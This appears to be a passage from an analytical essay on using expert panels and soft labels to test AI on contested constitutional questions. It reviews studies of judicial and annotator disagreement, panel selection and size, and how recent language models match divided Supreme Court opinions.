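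Xu and colleagues compared the lawyers' agreement on cases with and without certain features to find out which causes of disagreement mattered. The largest gap involved secondary complaints, which the Court's public database often omits. The researchers had added these back to the list the lawyers saw, but had not marked them as secondary. Kappa averaged 0.09 on these complaints and 0.28 on the rest. Agreement was also lower on Article 6, the right to a fair trial, at 0.15 against 0.26 elsewhere. Article 6 contains several separate rights, and the lawyers knew only that the applicant had relied on it. A lawyer who thought the complaint was about slow proceedings would highlight dates, while one who thought it was about a biased judge would highlight other things. Agreement also tended to be lower when the description of the facts was longer.

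Xu and colleagues conclude that the disagreement came mainly from an underspecified legal context, a problem that the writer of a constitutional test can reduce. The drone question should say how high the drone flew, how powerful its camera was, and whether the scholars are to consider only the constitution or police statutes as well. Otherwise each scholar will fill the gaps differently, and the soft label will combine nine answers to slightly different questions.

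The evidence for genuine legal ambiguity was weaker. The researchers expected the two lawyers to agree less on cases that had split the Court's own judges, but they agreed more, with a kappa of 0.34 against 0.22. Their explanation is that the law had settled by the time the lawyers read the cases. That seems doubtful, since the cases date from 2019 to 2022 and the study appeared in 2023. Perhaps a case that divides the judges depends on an obvious point, so two lawyers can see which facts matter even if they would decide it differently. Two lawyers and 40 cases are too few to settle this.

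### Split votes at the European Court of Human Rights

Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, studied the judges' own disagreements. They extracted the vote on each alleged breach from about 11,000 cases, which gave 17,604 case-article pairs. The judges split on about 7% of these pairs. When a seven-judge chamber split, the vote was six to one about 60% of the time.

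The Court's judges deliberate before they vote, so a colleague would probably have pointed out a simple oversight such as the missed fence. A split vote is therefore better evidence of a real dispute than a split in a first poll of experts who have never spoken to each other. But 7% may understate how often the judges began with different views, since a judge may drop a sound objection to avoid writing a dissent.

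A lone dissent is still hard to interpret. The bench includes a judge from the state that the applicant is suing. Earlier research cited by Xu and colleagues found that these national judges dissent more often than their colleagues when the Court finds a violation. Carelessness is unlikely to explain this pattern. The national judge may understand the country's law better than the others do, or may be reluctant to rule against the country, and the vote looks the same in either case.

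Xu and colleagues tested four features that they expected to be associated with more disagreement, which they measured by the entropy of the votes. They use natural logarithms, so entropy runs from 0 for a unanimous vote to 0.69 for an even split. A six-to-one vote has an entropy of 0.41, and a five-to-two vote has an entropy of 0.60.

| Feature of the case | Average entropy without it | Average entropy with it |
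|---|---|---|
| The defendant is a state with a strong democratic reputation | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| The applicant is vulnerable (ill-treatment cases only) | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| The Court listed it as a "key case" | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| A Grand Chamber of 17 judges heard it | 0.50 | 0.49 |

These averages must leave out the unanimous votes, because with 93% of votes at zero the overall average would be close to zero. They therefore measure how evenly the judges divided when they disagreed, and cannot show why they disagreed.

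Only the state's reputation was clearly associated with more disagreement, and the difference is tiny. The gap for vulnerable applicants is larger, but the link is uncertain because the reported p-value of 0.006 doesn't match the test statistic of −1.89, which would normally give about 0.06. The larger bench made no significant difference. Key cases, which often raise new legal questions, showed slightly less disagreement. Experts consulted for the study suggested that the Court chooses its key cases after deciding them and prefers those on which the judges agreed.

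Xu and colleagues conclude that disagreement has more to do with a case's social and political setting than with uncertainty in the law, but the results are too weak to support that conclusion. If the Court avoids listing disputed cases as key cases, the list is a poor measure of legal uncertainty, and the comparison includes no other measure of it. The link between disagreement and the state's reputation, if real, does suggest that carelessness isn't the only cause, since judges should overlook facts about as often whichever state is the defendant, but it doesn't show that the judges were arguing about law.

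### A small model and the split cases

Xu and colleagues also tested whether a language model performs worse on cases that divide judges. They used LegalBERT, a small model from 2020 that researchers must train for each task and that is very different from current chatbots. Given the facts and the alleged breaches, it predicted which breaches the Court would find. Its F1 score, out of 100, was 69.3 on unanimous votes and 53.7 on split votes.

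This gap would appear whether the judges were disputing the law or making mistakes. In either case, a four-to-three decision could easily have gone the other way, which is enough to make the outcome harder to predict.

A second measure of difficulty compares two versions of the model. One reads the facts and the other gets a blank page, so that it can learn only how often each outcome occurs. If g(y | x) is the first version's probability for the actual outcome y after reading the facts x, and g₀(y) is the second version's probability for the same outcome, then

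PVI = log₂ g(y | x) − log₂ g₀(y)

A high value of pointwise V-usable information (PVI) means a case is easy. PVI averaged 0.77 on unanimous votes and −0.12 on split votes, so the model did slightly worse on average on split votes with the facts than without them.

Among the split votes, however, the correlation between PVI and the entropy of the votes was only −0.068, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. LegalBERT did worse on split cases than on unanimous ones, but it didn't do noticeably worse as the judges divided more evenly. The test set contained only 112 split votes, and if most had a single dissenter, as in the whole dataset, their entropy varied little, which would make a correlation hard to detect.

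The researchers tried two ways of bringing the model's probabilities closer to the judges' votes. First, they trained it on the vote shares instead of the final outcome. Second, they used *temperature scaling*, which leaves the trained model unchanged but divides its raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. They used a constant of 5.5, which pulls every prediction strongly toward 50-50. The table gives the total variation distance from the judges' votes, or DistCE, where lower is better.

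| Version of LegalBERT | Unanimous votes | Split votes | All votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on outcomes | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Trained on vote shares | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Trained on outcomes, then temperature-scaled | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

Training on vote shares barely changed the distance, but it produced fewer extremely overconfident predictions. The F1 score on split votes fell to 46.2.

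Temperature scaling cut the distance between the model's predictions and the judges' split votes by nearly a third, but the gain comes from making wrong answers less confident, while right answers move slightly further from the vote. Scaling turns a prediction of 99% into about 70%. Suppose the judges voted six to one for a violation, a share of 0.86. If the model had been 99% sure of a violation, scaling increases its distance from the judges from 0.13 to 0.16. If it had been 99% sure that there was no violation, scaling reduces the distance from 0.85 to 0.55.

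A model that always answered 50-50 would do about as well as the scaled model on split votes. If 60% of the split votes on a seven-judge bench are six to one and the rest are closer, the 50-50 model's distance would be between 0.24 and 0.30. The scaled model's was 0.28. Scaling also made the fit worse on unanimous votes, which are the great majority. Xu and colleagues do not call the scaled model better either, noting that the judges' votes cluster near the two extremes while the scaled predictions spread toward the middle.

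Temperature scaling is usually used to make a model's confidence match how often it is right, and here it cut the average gap between the two from 0.24 to 0.03. A developer who reported only that improvement would seem to have fixed the model's uncertainty, even though the model had moved further from the judges overall.

### Whether the same judges keep dissenting

If judges disagree because they hold steady views, knowing which judge has a case should help predict the result. Zambrano tested this with 18,937 French appeal rulings on where a child should live after the parents separate. A language model extracted the facts of each case, such as what each parent had asked for and whether there was a history of abuse. Zambrano then trained a separate model for each of 13 judges who had more than 300 rulings, and one general model on the rulings of all the other judges.

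Zambrano reports that the models for individual judges were consistently more accurate than the general model, with a best F1 score of 92.85% against 82.63%, even though the general model had at least twenty times as much training data. The patterns learned from one judge reportedly did not transfer to others. But "consistently" is too strong, because the general model beat some of the 13 individual models in runs with two standard methods. It scored 78.7% and beat four with a random forest, and scored 80.0% and beat five with gradient boosting. Each individual model was also tested only on its own judge's cases, between 62 and 165 rulings, so a high score may mean that the judge had easier cases. The results fit the idea that judges have steady habits, but they don't establish it.

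Experts may also answer consistently out of habit rather than because of a view about the law. French law lists factors that a judge may consider in custody cases but doesn't weight them, so two judges can rule differently without either being wrong about the law. Zambrano also describes a study of asylum decisions by Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta, which compared three judges who granted asylum unusually often with three who rarely did. Outcomes for LGBTQIA+ claimants were 54% better with the first group. The six judges were chosen because they were extreme, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary judges. But a panel containing both kinds of judge would split the same way every time, and that split would be a poor guide to asylum law.

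The judges' identities can also indicate which state is the defendant. In another study that Zambrano cites, a model given only the judges' surnames predicted outcomes at the European Court of Human Rights with 65% accuracy. The bench includes a judge from the defendant state, so the surnames partly reveal which state it is.

The cleanest test would be to give two judges exactly the same file and compare their answers. Zambrano considers this impractical because judges tend to take offence at the suggestion that they are inconsistent. Scholars who join an expert panel, however, have already agreed to have their answers compared.

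### Settlements and appeals

Court votes exist only for disputes that reached a judgment. If the owner of the garden settles with the police, no court rules on the drone. If the police lose and decide not to appeal, nobody learns what the higher court would have decided. Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, use the term "label indeterminacy" for outcomes that can't be known because someone's choice, such as a settlement, changed what happened. They distinguish it from the older philosophical question of whether the law has a single answer. Even if Dworkin was right and the drone question has a single answer, a settlement would keep the court from giving it.

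Their experiment uses fair-trial cases from the European Court of Human Rights, 5,902 decided by an ordinary chamber and 191 by the Grand Chamber. They treat the Grand Chamber's decisions as the truth, because it has the final say. The label for a chamber case is then uncertain, since the Grand Chamber might have decided it differently. They compared nine ways of handling the chamber cases in training, five of them based on the judges' votes:

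- treat each judge's vote as a separate example;
- use the share of judges who voted for a violation, which is a soft label;
- record a violation if any judge found one;
- record no violation if any judge found none;
- keep only the unanimous cases.

For one chamber case, the average prediction of a violation was 0.93 when one judge's vote was enough to label a training case a violation, and 0.02 when the training data contained only unanimous cases. The facts and the type of model were the same, and only the handling of the training labels changed.

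No method predicted the Grand Chamber well. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, training on soft labels scored 0.02. The best method, which used only Grand Chamber cases, scored 0.23. With 34 test cases and large variation between runs, these scores can't show which method is best, and Steging and Zbiegień don't claim otherwise. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) describes a similar problem with defendants held in jail before trial, since nobody can know whether they would have come to court if released. How the unknown outcomes were treated mattered at least as much as the choice of model.

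A panel answering hypothetical questions avoids most of this, because nobody can settle a hypothetical case. The nearest equivalent to settling is skipping a question. If scholars tend to skip the questions they find hardest, the remaining answers will overstate the profession's confidence. Researchers can still calculate Krippendorff's alpha when answers are missing, but doing so doesn't recover the missing opinions.

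### What would separate dispute from error

A tester could ask the same scholars again a few months later. Suppose that all nine agree about the drone, but that each gives the wrong answer one time in three through inattention. The panel could easily split six to three, but the chance that the same three scholars, and nobody else, would dissent again is about 0.3%. If the split reflects steady views, the same three should dissent both times. The tester can also measure each scholar's consistency by calculating a kappa between their first and second answers.

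Scholars may remember their first answers, so the second version should change the names and incidental details of the case. The law may also have changed between rounds. A second round catches only random slips, because a scholar who misunderstands a precedent will make the same mistake both times.

Written reasons would expose some of those fixed mistakes. The highlighting in the two-lawyer study could not, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may mark the same passage for different reasons. They suggest that free-text explanations might work better. For example, a scholar who writes that the garden had no fence has misread the question, but one who writes that "home" means the building has not. The tester could also ask each scholar which additional fact would change their answer. If several name the height of the drone, the question is incomplete and the tester should rewrite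 it before counting votes.

Scholars who disagree about method will also disagree about which reasons count as errors. It would be safer to limit corrections to misread facts, misquoted texts and reliance on overruled cases, and to let the scholars make the corrections themselves.

The panel could also vote before and after a discussion. People who have overlooked something should change their answers when a colleague points it out, but senior members may also sway the others. The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed to collect expert forecasts, reduces this pressure by having experts exchange reasons anonymously and then answer again in private. A constitutional panel could do the same and require anyone who switches to say which argument or fact persuaded them.

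On the drone question, the scholar who missed the fence would probably switch, which would move the soft label from (0.67, 0.33) to (0.78, 0.22). The scholar who imagined a very high drone might switch too, once the question included the height. If the last dissenter has read and answered the others' arguments and still thinks that "home" means the building, the tester can't call that view an error without taking the majority's side.

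## Who sits on the panel and how many members it needs

Even after removing every careless answer to the drone question, a tester could get a different soft label by asking nine other people. Judges may divide differently from professors, so the tester has to decide which profession's answers should count. Two groups of nine professors may also divide differently, but that difference may simply reflect chance in who joined, and a larger panel reduces this effect.

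### Judges and their recorded votes

Judges have the strongest claim to a place on the panel because their rulings bind everyone else, but their answers to a questionnaire bind nobody. Most sitting judges would probably refuse to answer one, since codes of judicial conduct commonly discourage comment on questions that may come before the court. A tester who wants their views usually has to take them from their votes in past cases. Retired judges are freer to answer.

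Those votes cover only disputes that reached a judgment, and such disputes are unusual. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that people tend to settle when both sides can see who would win, which leaves judges with the closer cases. The US Supreme Court then chooses which appeals to hear, and often takes questions on which lower courts have disagreed. Its justices disagree in roughly half of their decisions, whereas judges on the European Court of Human Rights disagree on about 7% of alleged breaches. A test built from Supreme Court votes would make constitutional law look more contested than it is in an official's ordinary work.

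A judge may also be voting on a different question from the tester's. A judge who sides with the police may think the police needed no warrant, or only that the householder sued too late.

Some constitutional courts, including Italy's Constitutional Court and France's Constitutional Council, issue each decision in the name of the whole body and publish no dissents or vote counts with it. A tester can use their rulings to write an answer key, but can't get a soft label from them. France opens the minutes of the Council's deliberations after 25 years, which is too late for a test of current law. Germany, by contrast, has let its constitutional judges publish dissents since 1970.

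Politicians choose many of these judges. *The Legal Academy's Ideological Uniformity* (Bonica, Chilton and colleagues, 2018) describes US federal judges as explicitly political appointees. In Germany, the two houses of parliament each elect half of the constitutional court by a two-thirds majority, so the parties have to agree on candidates. In Italy, the president, parliament and the senior courts each choose five of the constitutional court's fifteen judges. A soft label made from judges' votes therefore partly reflects who won past elections, and a government that changed the court's membership would also change the target. Some people would defend this, because having elected politicians choose judges gives a court part of its democratic legitimacy.

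### Scholars, practising lawyers and mixed panels

Constitutional scholars can answer any question the tester writes, including questions no court will ever hear. Their answers aren't legally binding, but they may still be evidence of what the law is. Martínez and Tobia (2023), in *What Do Law Professors Believe About Law and the Legal Academy?*, argue that broad agreement among law professors is a reason to think a legal claim is true, much as agreement among economists or climate scientists is in their fields. They add that some theories ground law in the shared practice of legal officials, so if professors count as officials, their consensus would partly determine what the law is. They also acknowledge that the agreement might not be evidence if politics entirely explained the professors' views.

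This argument relies on consensus, which contested questions lack. It is therefore a much stronger reason to use professors to identify settled law than to treat a six-to-three split among them as authoritative. The split can be defended only on the more modest ground that nobody has a better record of what competent people think.

Law faculties choose their own professors, mainly for their writing, and the public has no say. Bonica and colleagues found that graduates of five law schools hold roughly a third of legal academic posts in the United States. A panel of scholars also leaves out most of the people who apply the constitution in their daily work.

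Practising lawyers know which arguments judges and officials take seriously, and a careful official would call a lawyer about the drone. But most lawyers rarely handle constitutional questions. Those who handle them most often may be government lawyers, who work for the institution that the constitution limits. A practising lawyer's opinion has no more legal force than a professor's, and practising lawyers lack the published record that lets others examine a professor's views.

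A mixed panel fills some of these gaps but can hide where the disagreement lies. Suppose the nine members are three retired judges, three scholars and three practising lawyers. A six-to-three split could mean that the scholars disagree with everybody else, or that each group has one dissenter. Publishing each group's split would show which. But a split among three people would mean very little, so a mixed panel needs more members than a panel from one profession.

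### The politics of law professors

There is good evidence on the political views of American law professors. Bonica and colleagues matched the 10,040 professors in a 2012 directory to records of political donations and found donations by 6,441, or 64%. Each donor gets a score based on which candidates received the money. For example, someone who gave only to Barack Obama scores −1.16, and someone who gave only to Mitt Romney scores 0.90. Bonica and colleagues counted anyone above zero as conservative.

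By this measure, 15% of law professors were conservative, compared with 35% of lawyers, 45% of federal district judges and 52% of federal appeals judges. Among people from the same law schools and fields, the gap between professors and lawyers was 11 percentage points rather than 20. Only 32% of professors were moderate in either direction, compared with 67% of lawyers.

The figures leave out everyone who never donated, and a donation is an imperfect sign of someone's politics. The figures are also old. *Ideological Concordance Between Students and Professors* (Bonica, Chilton and colleagues, 2024) reports that professors became more liberal over more than twenty years, though they became more conservative than their students.

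In the summer of 2021, Martínez and Tobia emailed a survey to 3,246 people at fifty highly ranked law schools, and 555 law professors (17.1%) took part. Another 112 people joined through a public link. Of those recruited by email, about 77% called themselves liberal to some degree, 13% middle of the road and 9% conservative. The conservative share was 6% at the top twenty schools and 12% at the next thirty, which fits Bonica and colleagues' finding that more prestigious schools have fewer conservatives. Inviting only famous professors would make the panel less typical of the profession.

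Panel members' politics matter only if they affect their legal answers. Bonica and colleagues cite research in which ideology predicted judges' votes and even the conclusions of professors' research. Interpretive method may matter as much. Fewer than 20% of the professors surveyed by Martínez and Tobia endorsed originalism, the view that a constitution keeps the meaning it had when it was adopted, yet several sitting Supreme Court justices call themselves originalists. A model that matched the professors closely could be a poor guide to that court.

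Views on the drone question don't divide neatly along party lines. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the police need a warrant to scan a home with a thermal camera. The conservative Antonin Scalia wrote the majority opinion, which the liberal Ruth Bader Ginsburg joined, and the liberal John Paul Stevens wrote the dissent.

### What reweighting does to a soft label

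If political groups do answer differently, the tester can reweight the panel to resemble another population. Let w be the share of conservatives in that population, c the share of conservative panel members who answer "yes", and l the share of liberal members who do. The reweighted share is

p = w·c + (1 − w)·l

Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of conservative scholars and 75% of liberal scholars think the police needed a warrant. With Bonica and colleagues' figures for w, the same answers produce four different soft labels.

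| Panel weighted to resemble | Conservative share | Soft label (yes, no) |
|---|---|---|
| Law professors | 15% | (0.67, 0.33) |
| Lawyers | 35% | (0.56, 0.44) |
| Federal district judges | 45% | (0.50, 0.50) |
| Federal appeals judges | 52% | (0.46, 0.54) |

The majority has moved from "yes" to "no", although nobody on the panel has changed their mind. A model that matched the professors exactly would get a soft accuracy of 0.80 against the last label. If conservatives and liberals gave the same answers, all four labels would be identical, so it would be sensible to check whether their answers differ before arguing about weights.

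Reweighting also makes the result less certain, because it relies heavily on a few people. In a panel of 100 professors with 15 conservatives, matching the appeals judges means counting each conservative about six times as much as each liberal. A standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample is

(Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

where wᵢ is the weight of member i. Here it gives about 48, so the tester has paid for 100 opinions and got the precision of 48. In a panel of nine with one conservative, that person would have 52% of the vote.

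### How many experts are enough

If the tester draws nine scholars at random and six say "yes", the share in the whole profession could be quite different from two thirds. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of shares reasonably consistent with the result:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of experts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is the typical distance between the panel's share and the profession's.

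| Panel | Standard error | 95% interval for "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 9 | 16 points | 35% to 88% |
| 20 of 30 | 9 points | 49% to 81% |
| 67 of 100 | 5 points | 57% to 75% |
| 200 of 300 | 3 points | 61% to 72% |

A panel of nine scholars can't reliably show which side has the majority. If two thirds of the profession favour a warrant, a random panel of nine will produce a majority against it about one time in seven. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many people.

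A small panel also makes it harder to tell models apart. If one model gives exactly the profession's split, (0.67, 0.33), and another always answers 50-50, their soft accuracies against the whole profession are 1.00 and 0.83. Against random panels of nine, they average about 0.88 and 0.81. The better model's lead shrinks from 0.17 to about 0.07, and no model could reliably score close to 1.

These figures apply to panels selected at random from a much larger profession. A small country may have only thirty constitutional scholars, and asking all thirty would remove sampling error. The interval also doesn't apply to a court of nine judges if the tester only wants to know how that court divided, because the nine are the whole court.

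Adding members to a panel doesn't correct for the experts who never reply. About five in six of the professors whom Martínez and Tobia emailed did not take part in their survey. If scholars who think that constitutional questions have no right answers also tend to ignore surveys about them, a panel of 300 will underrepresent those scholars as much as a panel of nine. Of the professors who replied by email, 105 listed constitutional law as a specialty, so a panel of 100 constitutional scholars seems possible in the United States. Recruiting them might take as much effort as that survey did, and a test would take far more of their time than a survey does.

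### When members vote together

A panel has less information than its size suggests if its members tend to answer alike. Let r be the correlation between two members' answers, beyond what the profession's overall split would produce. Then n members carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

When the profession splits two to one, two independent members agree about 56% of the time. If members' views have a correlation of 0.4, two members agree about 73% of the time, and nine members count as only about two independent ones (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.4)).

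| Correlation | Nine members count as | 100 members count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the correlation between members is 0.4, a panel of any size gives no more information than two and a half independent people would. A tester could easily cause this correlation by asking one scholar to recommend colleagues, who then recommend theirs.

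We don't know how strong the correlation would be among constitutional scholars, but evidence from the Supreme Court suggests that legal experts can form lasting blocs. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2011), in *Justice Blocks and Predictability of U.S. Supreme Court Votes*, tried to predict each justice's vote from the other eight votes in the same case and the Court's earlier record. Their model used no information about the law or the facts. It grouped justices and cases by voting patterns and averaged its predictions over many possible groupings. The study used up to 150 cases from each period of the Court between 1953 and 2004, leaving out those with complications such as an absent justice.

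The model predicted 83% of votes correctly. To see how much of this came from lasting alliances, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo shuffled the votes within each case, which kept the count the same but broke any link between particular justices. On the shuffled votes, the model was right 71% of the time. In an earlier study of one term, legal experts predicted 67.9% of votes correctly, though they had to predict before the decision and without seeing how the other justices voted.

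In five-to-four decisions, the model was right 77% of the time, while the rule of following the majority of the other eight justices was right only 28% of the time. That rule does worse than a coin toss because it is always wrong when the missing justice was in the minority, where the others split five to three, and is only a guess when the others are tied. A coin toss, at 50%, is a fairer comparison, and the model still does much better.

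The most common group of five accounted for fewer than half of the five-to-four decisions, so the blocs were not just two political camps. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo think the pattern probably reflects settled attitudes toward the law, which could include views on method. But the justices also discuss cases, and a justice who regularly persuaded the same colleagues would produce a similar pattern. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo measured how predictable the votes were and did not estimate r, so the 0.4 above is only an example.

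Drawing scholars at random, one at a time, and polling them separately removes the correlation between their answers to any single question, but blocs can still skew a whole test. If the nine panelists happen to include too many scholars who read the law strictly by its wording, the panel's answers to every question about searches will lean the same way, and adding questions won't cancel the error.

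Rotating members between questions lets the luck of who joined largely average out over the test, without adding to the total hours. Suppose a test has 200 questions, each answer takes ten minutes, and the tester wants nine answers to each question. Nine scholars answering everything would need 300 hours in total, or about 33 hours each. A hundred scholars answering 18 questions each would need the same total, but only three hours each. However, few scholars would answer the same questions, so it would be harder to see whether the same people keep dissenting. Giving everyone a short set of the same questions would help.

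### Choosing the members and counting their answers

With random selection, nobody can accuse the tester of picking friends, but a small panel can miss an entire school of thought. If 15% of scholars are conservative, a random panel of nine will include none of them about 23% of the time. Stratified selection avoids this by dividing the profession into groups and drawing a set number from each. It also improves precision a little. In the invented example, where 20% of conservatives and 75% of liberals say "yes", a stratified panel of 100 is about as precise as a random panel of 121.

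The tester then has to choose the groups, and each choice implies a view about which differences matter. Grouping by politics treats scholars as representatives of a party, which many would resent, and outside the United States there may be no donation records to show their politics. Grouping by interpretive method seems easier to defend, because a difference in method gives scholars a legal reason to disagree about the drone.

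Equal votes are simple and give the tester no weights to adjust after seeing the answers. The argument for weighted votes is that some members know more. If the three scholars who answered "no" are the only specialists in police searches, counting their votes twice changes the label from (0.67, 0.33) to (0.50, 0.50). But a specialist may have a stake in a theory they have defended for years. Weighting members by past accuracy would require an answer key, which contested questions lack. Equal votes are probably the better default, with any weighted version published alongside them.

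An "unsettled" option for the panel needs careful wording. In a 2014 survey of philosophers that Martínez and Tobia used as a model, people who didn't choose a side could say that they knew too little about the issue, that the question was unclear, or that there was no fact of the matter. A constitutional test should record these answers separately, because only the last is a view about the law. One could object that such an option lets experts avoid the hardest questions, which a judge would have to decide. The tester could ask for a "yes" or "no" first and then ask whether the law settles the matter.

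Martínez and Tobia let professors rate each answer separately, from "reject" to "accept". Majorities endorsed textualism, purposivism and pragmatism as ways to read statutes. If the survey had forced everyone to choose one, the results would have looked like a three-way split among people who accept several methods. Some of the nine scholars may likewise think a court could lawfully rule either way on the drone.

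Discussion before voting corrects mistakes and makes the panel more like a court. It also makes members' votes more correlated. A scholar who switches sides after hearing a good argument may now be right about the law, but their vote is a worse guide to how opinion is divided among the rest of the profession, who haven't heard it.

Some evidence suggests that open discussion would also suppress views. ABA Journal's *Majority of law school faculty self-censor* describes a survey of nearly 2,000 staff at 192 American law schools. Most felt unable to express their opinions freely because they feared how students, colleagues or administrators would react. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, which produced the survey, campaigns for free speech. A general reluctance to speak also may not extend to a technical question about drones. Still, the survey is a reason to collect members'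 answers privately first and keep their names confidential, even if they talk afterwards.

### Who could run the panel

Someone has to recruit and pay these experts, and ask them again when the law changes. In *There is no free benchmark* (2026), Guha, Zhang and colleagues consider which institutions could build and maintain public tests of legal AI. They point out that trained legal annotators are expensive and that tasks on which experts disagree need more of them.

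They find no institution with the right combination of money, skill and incentives. Companies that sell legal AI have the money and technical skill, but also a reason to choose questions that suit their products. Law firms know how people use the tools, but they compete with each other and would rather keep good information to themselves. Academics are more independent and can design rigorous tests, but they often lack funds, and journals reward them for creating a new test but hardly at all for updating an old one. Public bodies have a mandate to cover the whole market, but lack technical expertise.

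If there is plenty of money, Guha and colleagues favour a single independent institution that repeats the test regularly. Their example is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has tested facial recognition systems since 1994 and keeps its test data private. If there is less money, they suggest a consortium in which public bodies choose the tasks, academics design the test, and law firms supply funds and legal knowledge. Bar associations could reward participating lawyers with credit toward their compulsory training. If there is very little money, they recommend research grants for narrow tests.

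They have commercial legal tools in mind, but in a constitutional test of government agents the customer is the government, which the constitution exists partly to restrain. A ministry that wants to use an agent has much the same reason as a company to choose easy questions and friendly experts. The consortium looks safer for this purpose, provided that no part of the government being tested chooses the questions or the panel. Universities could draw the panel's members at random from a public list.

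The organiser would also have to decide what to publish. Releasing every scholar's answers lets others check for blocs and try different weights. But once questions and answers are online, developers may train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, and a high score could then reflect memorised answers. The organiser could keep the current questions private and release them, with the answers, once the test no longer uses them. The organiser would then have to pay the scholars to answer a new set for each edition.

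## How closely language models match divided legal opinion

A model can do well on a test built from real court cases by remembering how the court ruled. This is a concern for *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (October 2026), the most recent comparison of language models with divided judges. Its dataset, LePhilBench, contains 489 US Supreme Court cases decided between December 2005 and June 2025. Each case has exactly one opinion for the Court and one dissent, which give opposite answers to the main legal question.

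The researchers chose the 110 test cases by taking the five latest opinions for the Court and the five latest dissents by each of the 11 justices who had written the most opinions. Three annotators answered 14 questions about the legal philosophy of every opinion, such as whether it follows the text of a law or its purpose, and whether it applies rules strictly or considers the consequences. They could also answer "Unknown/Hard to Say". They needed more than an hour per case and produced 9,240 labels.

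A specialist in US constitutional law helped design the questions. The three annotators had all studied legal theory, but one had only an undergraduate degree and the other two were still students, so they were not the expert panel a constitutional test needs.

Ten models from 2026 answered the same questions: three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna), Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, three versions of Qwen3.7, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3. The study did not test Claude Fable 5.1 or Gemini 4 Argon, which were near the top of the Vals AI legal ranking that month.

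### Whether models hesitate where people disagree

The models agreed with the annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. On the five questions with the most agreement, which include whether an opinion relies on a law's text or its purpose, two annotators gave the same answer 76% to 81% of the time, and a model and an annotator did so 75% to 79% of the time. The hardest question was whether an opinion favours treating everyone alike or correcting the disadvantages of some groups. Two annotators agreed on it 50.8% of the time, and a model and an annotator agreed 48.2% of the time.

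Matching the annotators' rate of agreement with each other is easier than it may seem, because a model that always picked the majority answer would exceed it. When three annotators split two to one, only one of their three pairs agrees, but the majority answer matches two of the three annotators.

The models' answers to questions that divided the annotators are more relevant to soft labels. Every model chose "Hard to Say" more often when the annotators split two to one than when they were unanimous, and more often still when all three differed. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* concludes that models are uncertain about the same matters as people, which would be a form of human calibration.

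The models may have been responding to a lack of information in the opinion rather than to a dispute about its meaning. With only three options, the annotators can all differ only if one of them chose "Hard to Say", and that annotator may have chosen it because the opinion contained little about the point.

Answering "Hard to Say" is also different from matching a split among annotators. If two annotators say that an opinion follows the text and a third says that it follows the purpose, the soft label is (0.67, 0.33, 0), where the last number is for "Hard to Say". A model that puts all its probability on "Hard to Say" gets a soft accuracy of 0, while one that puts it all on the minority answer gets 0.33. For most of the ten models, the most common disagreement was an annotator choosing a side and the model answering "Hard to Say". For GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models, it was the model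 and the annotator choosing opposite sides.

LePhilBench keeps each annotator's labels, so a tester could use it to calculate soft accuracy. The published results instead compare each model's answer with individual labels, the majority label or the unanimous one. The task is also to describe an opinion a judge has already written, which is easier than deciding what the constitution requires.

### Siding with the Court

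In the second test, the models predict how a justice would answer the main legal question in a case. Each case appears twice, once for the author of the Court's opinion and once for the dissenter. The prompt includes the facts and the question but not the justice's name. Without further information, the two versions are identical, so the model is right about exactly one of the two justices and its accuracy must be 50%.

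On average, the models sided with the Court in 90.88% of these divided cases. Always giving the more common answer, "yes" or "no", would have matched the Court in 57.27%.

The researchers then gave each model a profile of the justice. The profile contained averages, between −1 and 1, of the labels a language model had given the justice's earlier opinions on the 14 questions. Accuracy rose by about 12 points, to 61.74%.

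| Model | Sided with the Court, no profile | Right about the Court's author, with profile | Right about the dissenter, with profile | Overall, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.9% | 89.1% | 53.3% | 71.2% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 92.7% | 80.0% | 57.0% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 92.4% | 84.6% | 49.4% | 67.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7% | 81.5% | 48.8% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.2% | 88.2% | 35.8% | 62.0% |
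| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.7% | 86.4% | 37.3% | 61.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.2% | 74.2% | 46.1% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 76.7% | 76.4% | 37.0% | 56.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.9% | 86.4% | 20.6% | 53.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 91.5% | 82.7% | 20.3% | 51.5% |

The gain from the profile appears to be real. A meaningless profile might have changed a model's first answer, but it would have spoiled as many correct predictions as it fixed, leaving overall accuracy at 50%. The profile still added about 10 points when the researchers removed the question about conservatism and liberalism, so the gain did not come only from party politics. Even with the profile, only two models were right about the dissenter more than half the time, while the others usually put the dissenter on the Court's side.

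A model may also be able to identify a well-known justice from a profile of 14 numbers. The researchers accept that it is hard to separate the effect of reasoning with the profile from the effect of training data about the justices and the cases. They suggest testing with unfamiliar cases and altered profiles.

Siding with the majority 91% of the time would be a poor result under soft scoring. If the justices had split six to three in every case and a model always gave the same answer to the same question, its soft accuracy against their votes would average about 0.64, compared with 0.83 for a model that always answered 50-50.

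### Split appeals with the names changed

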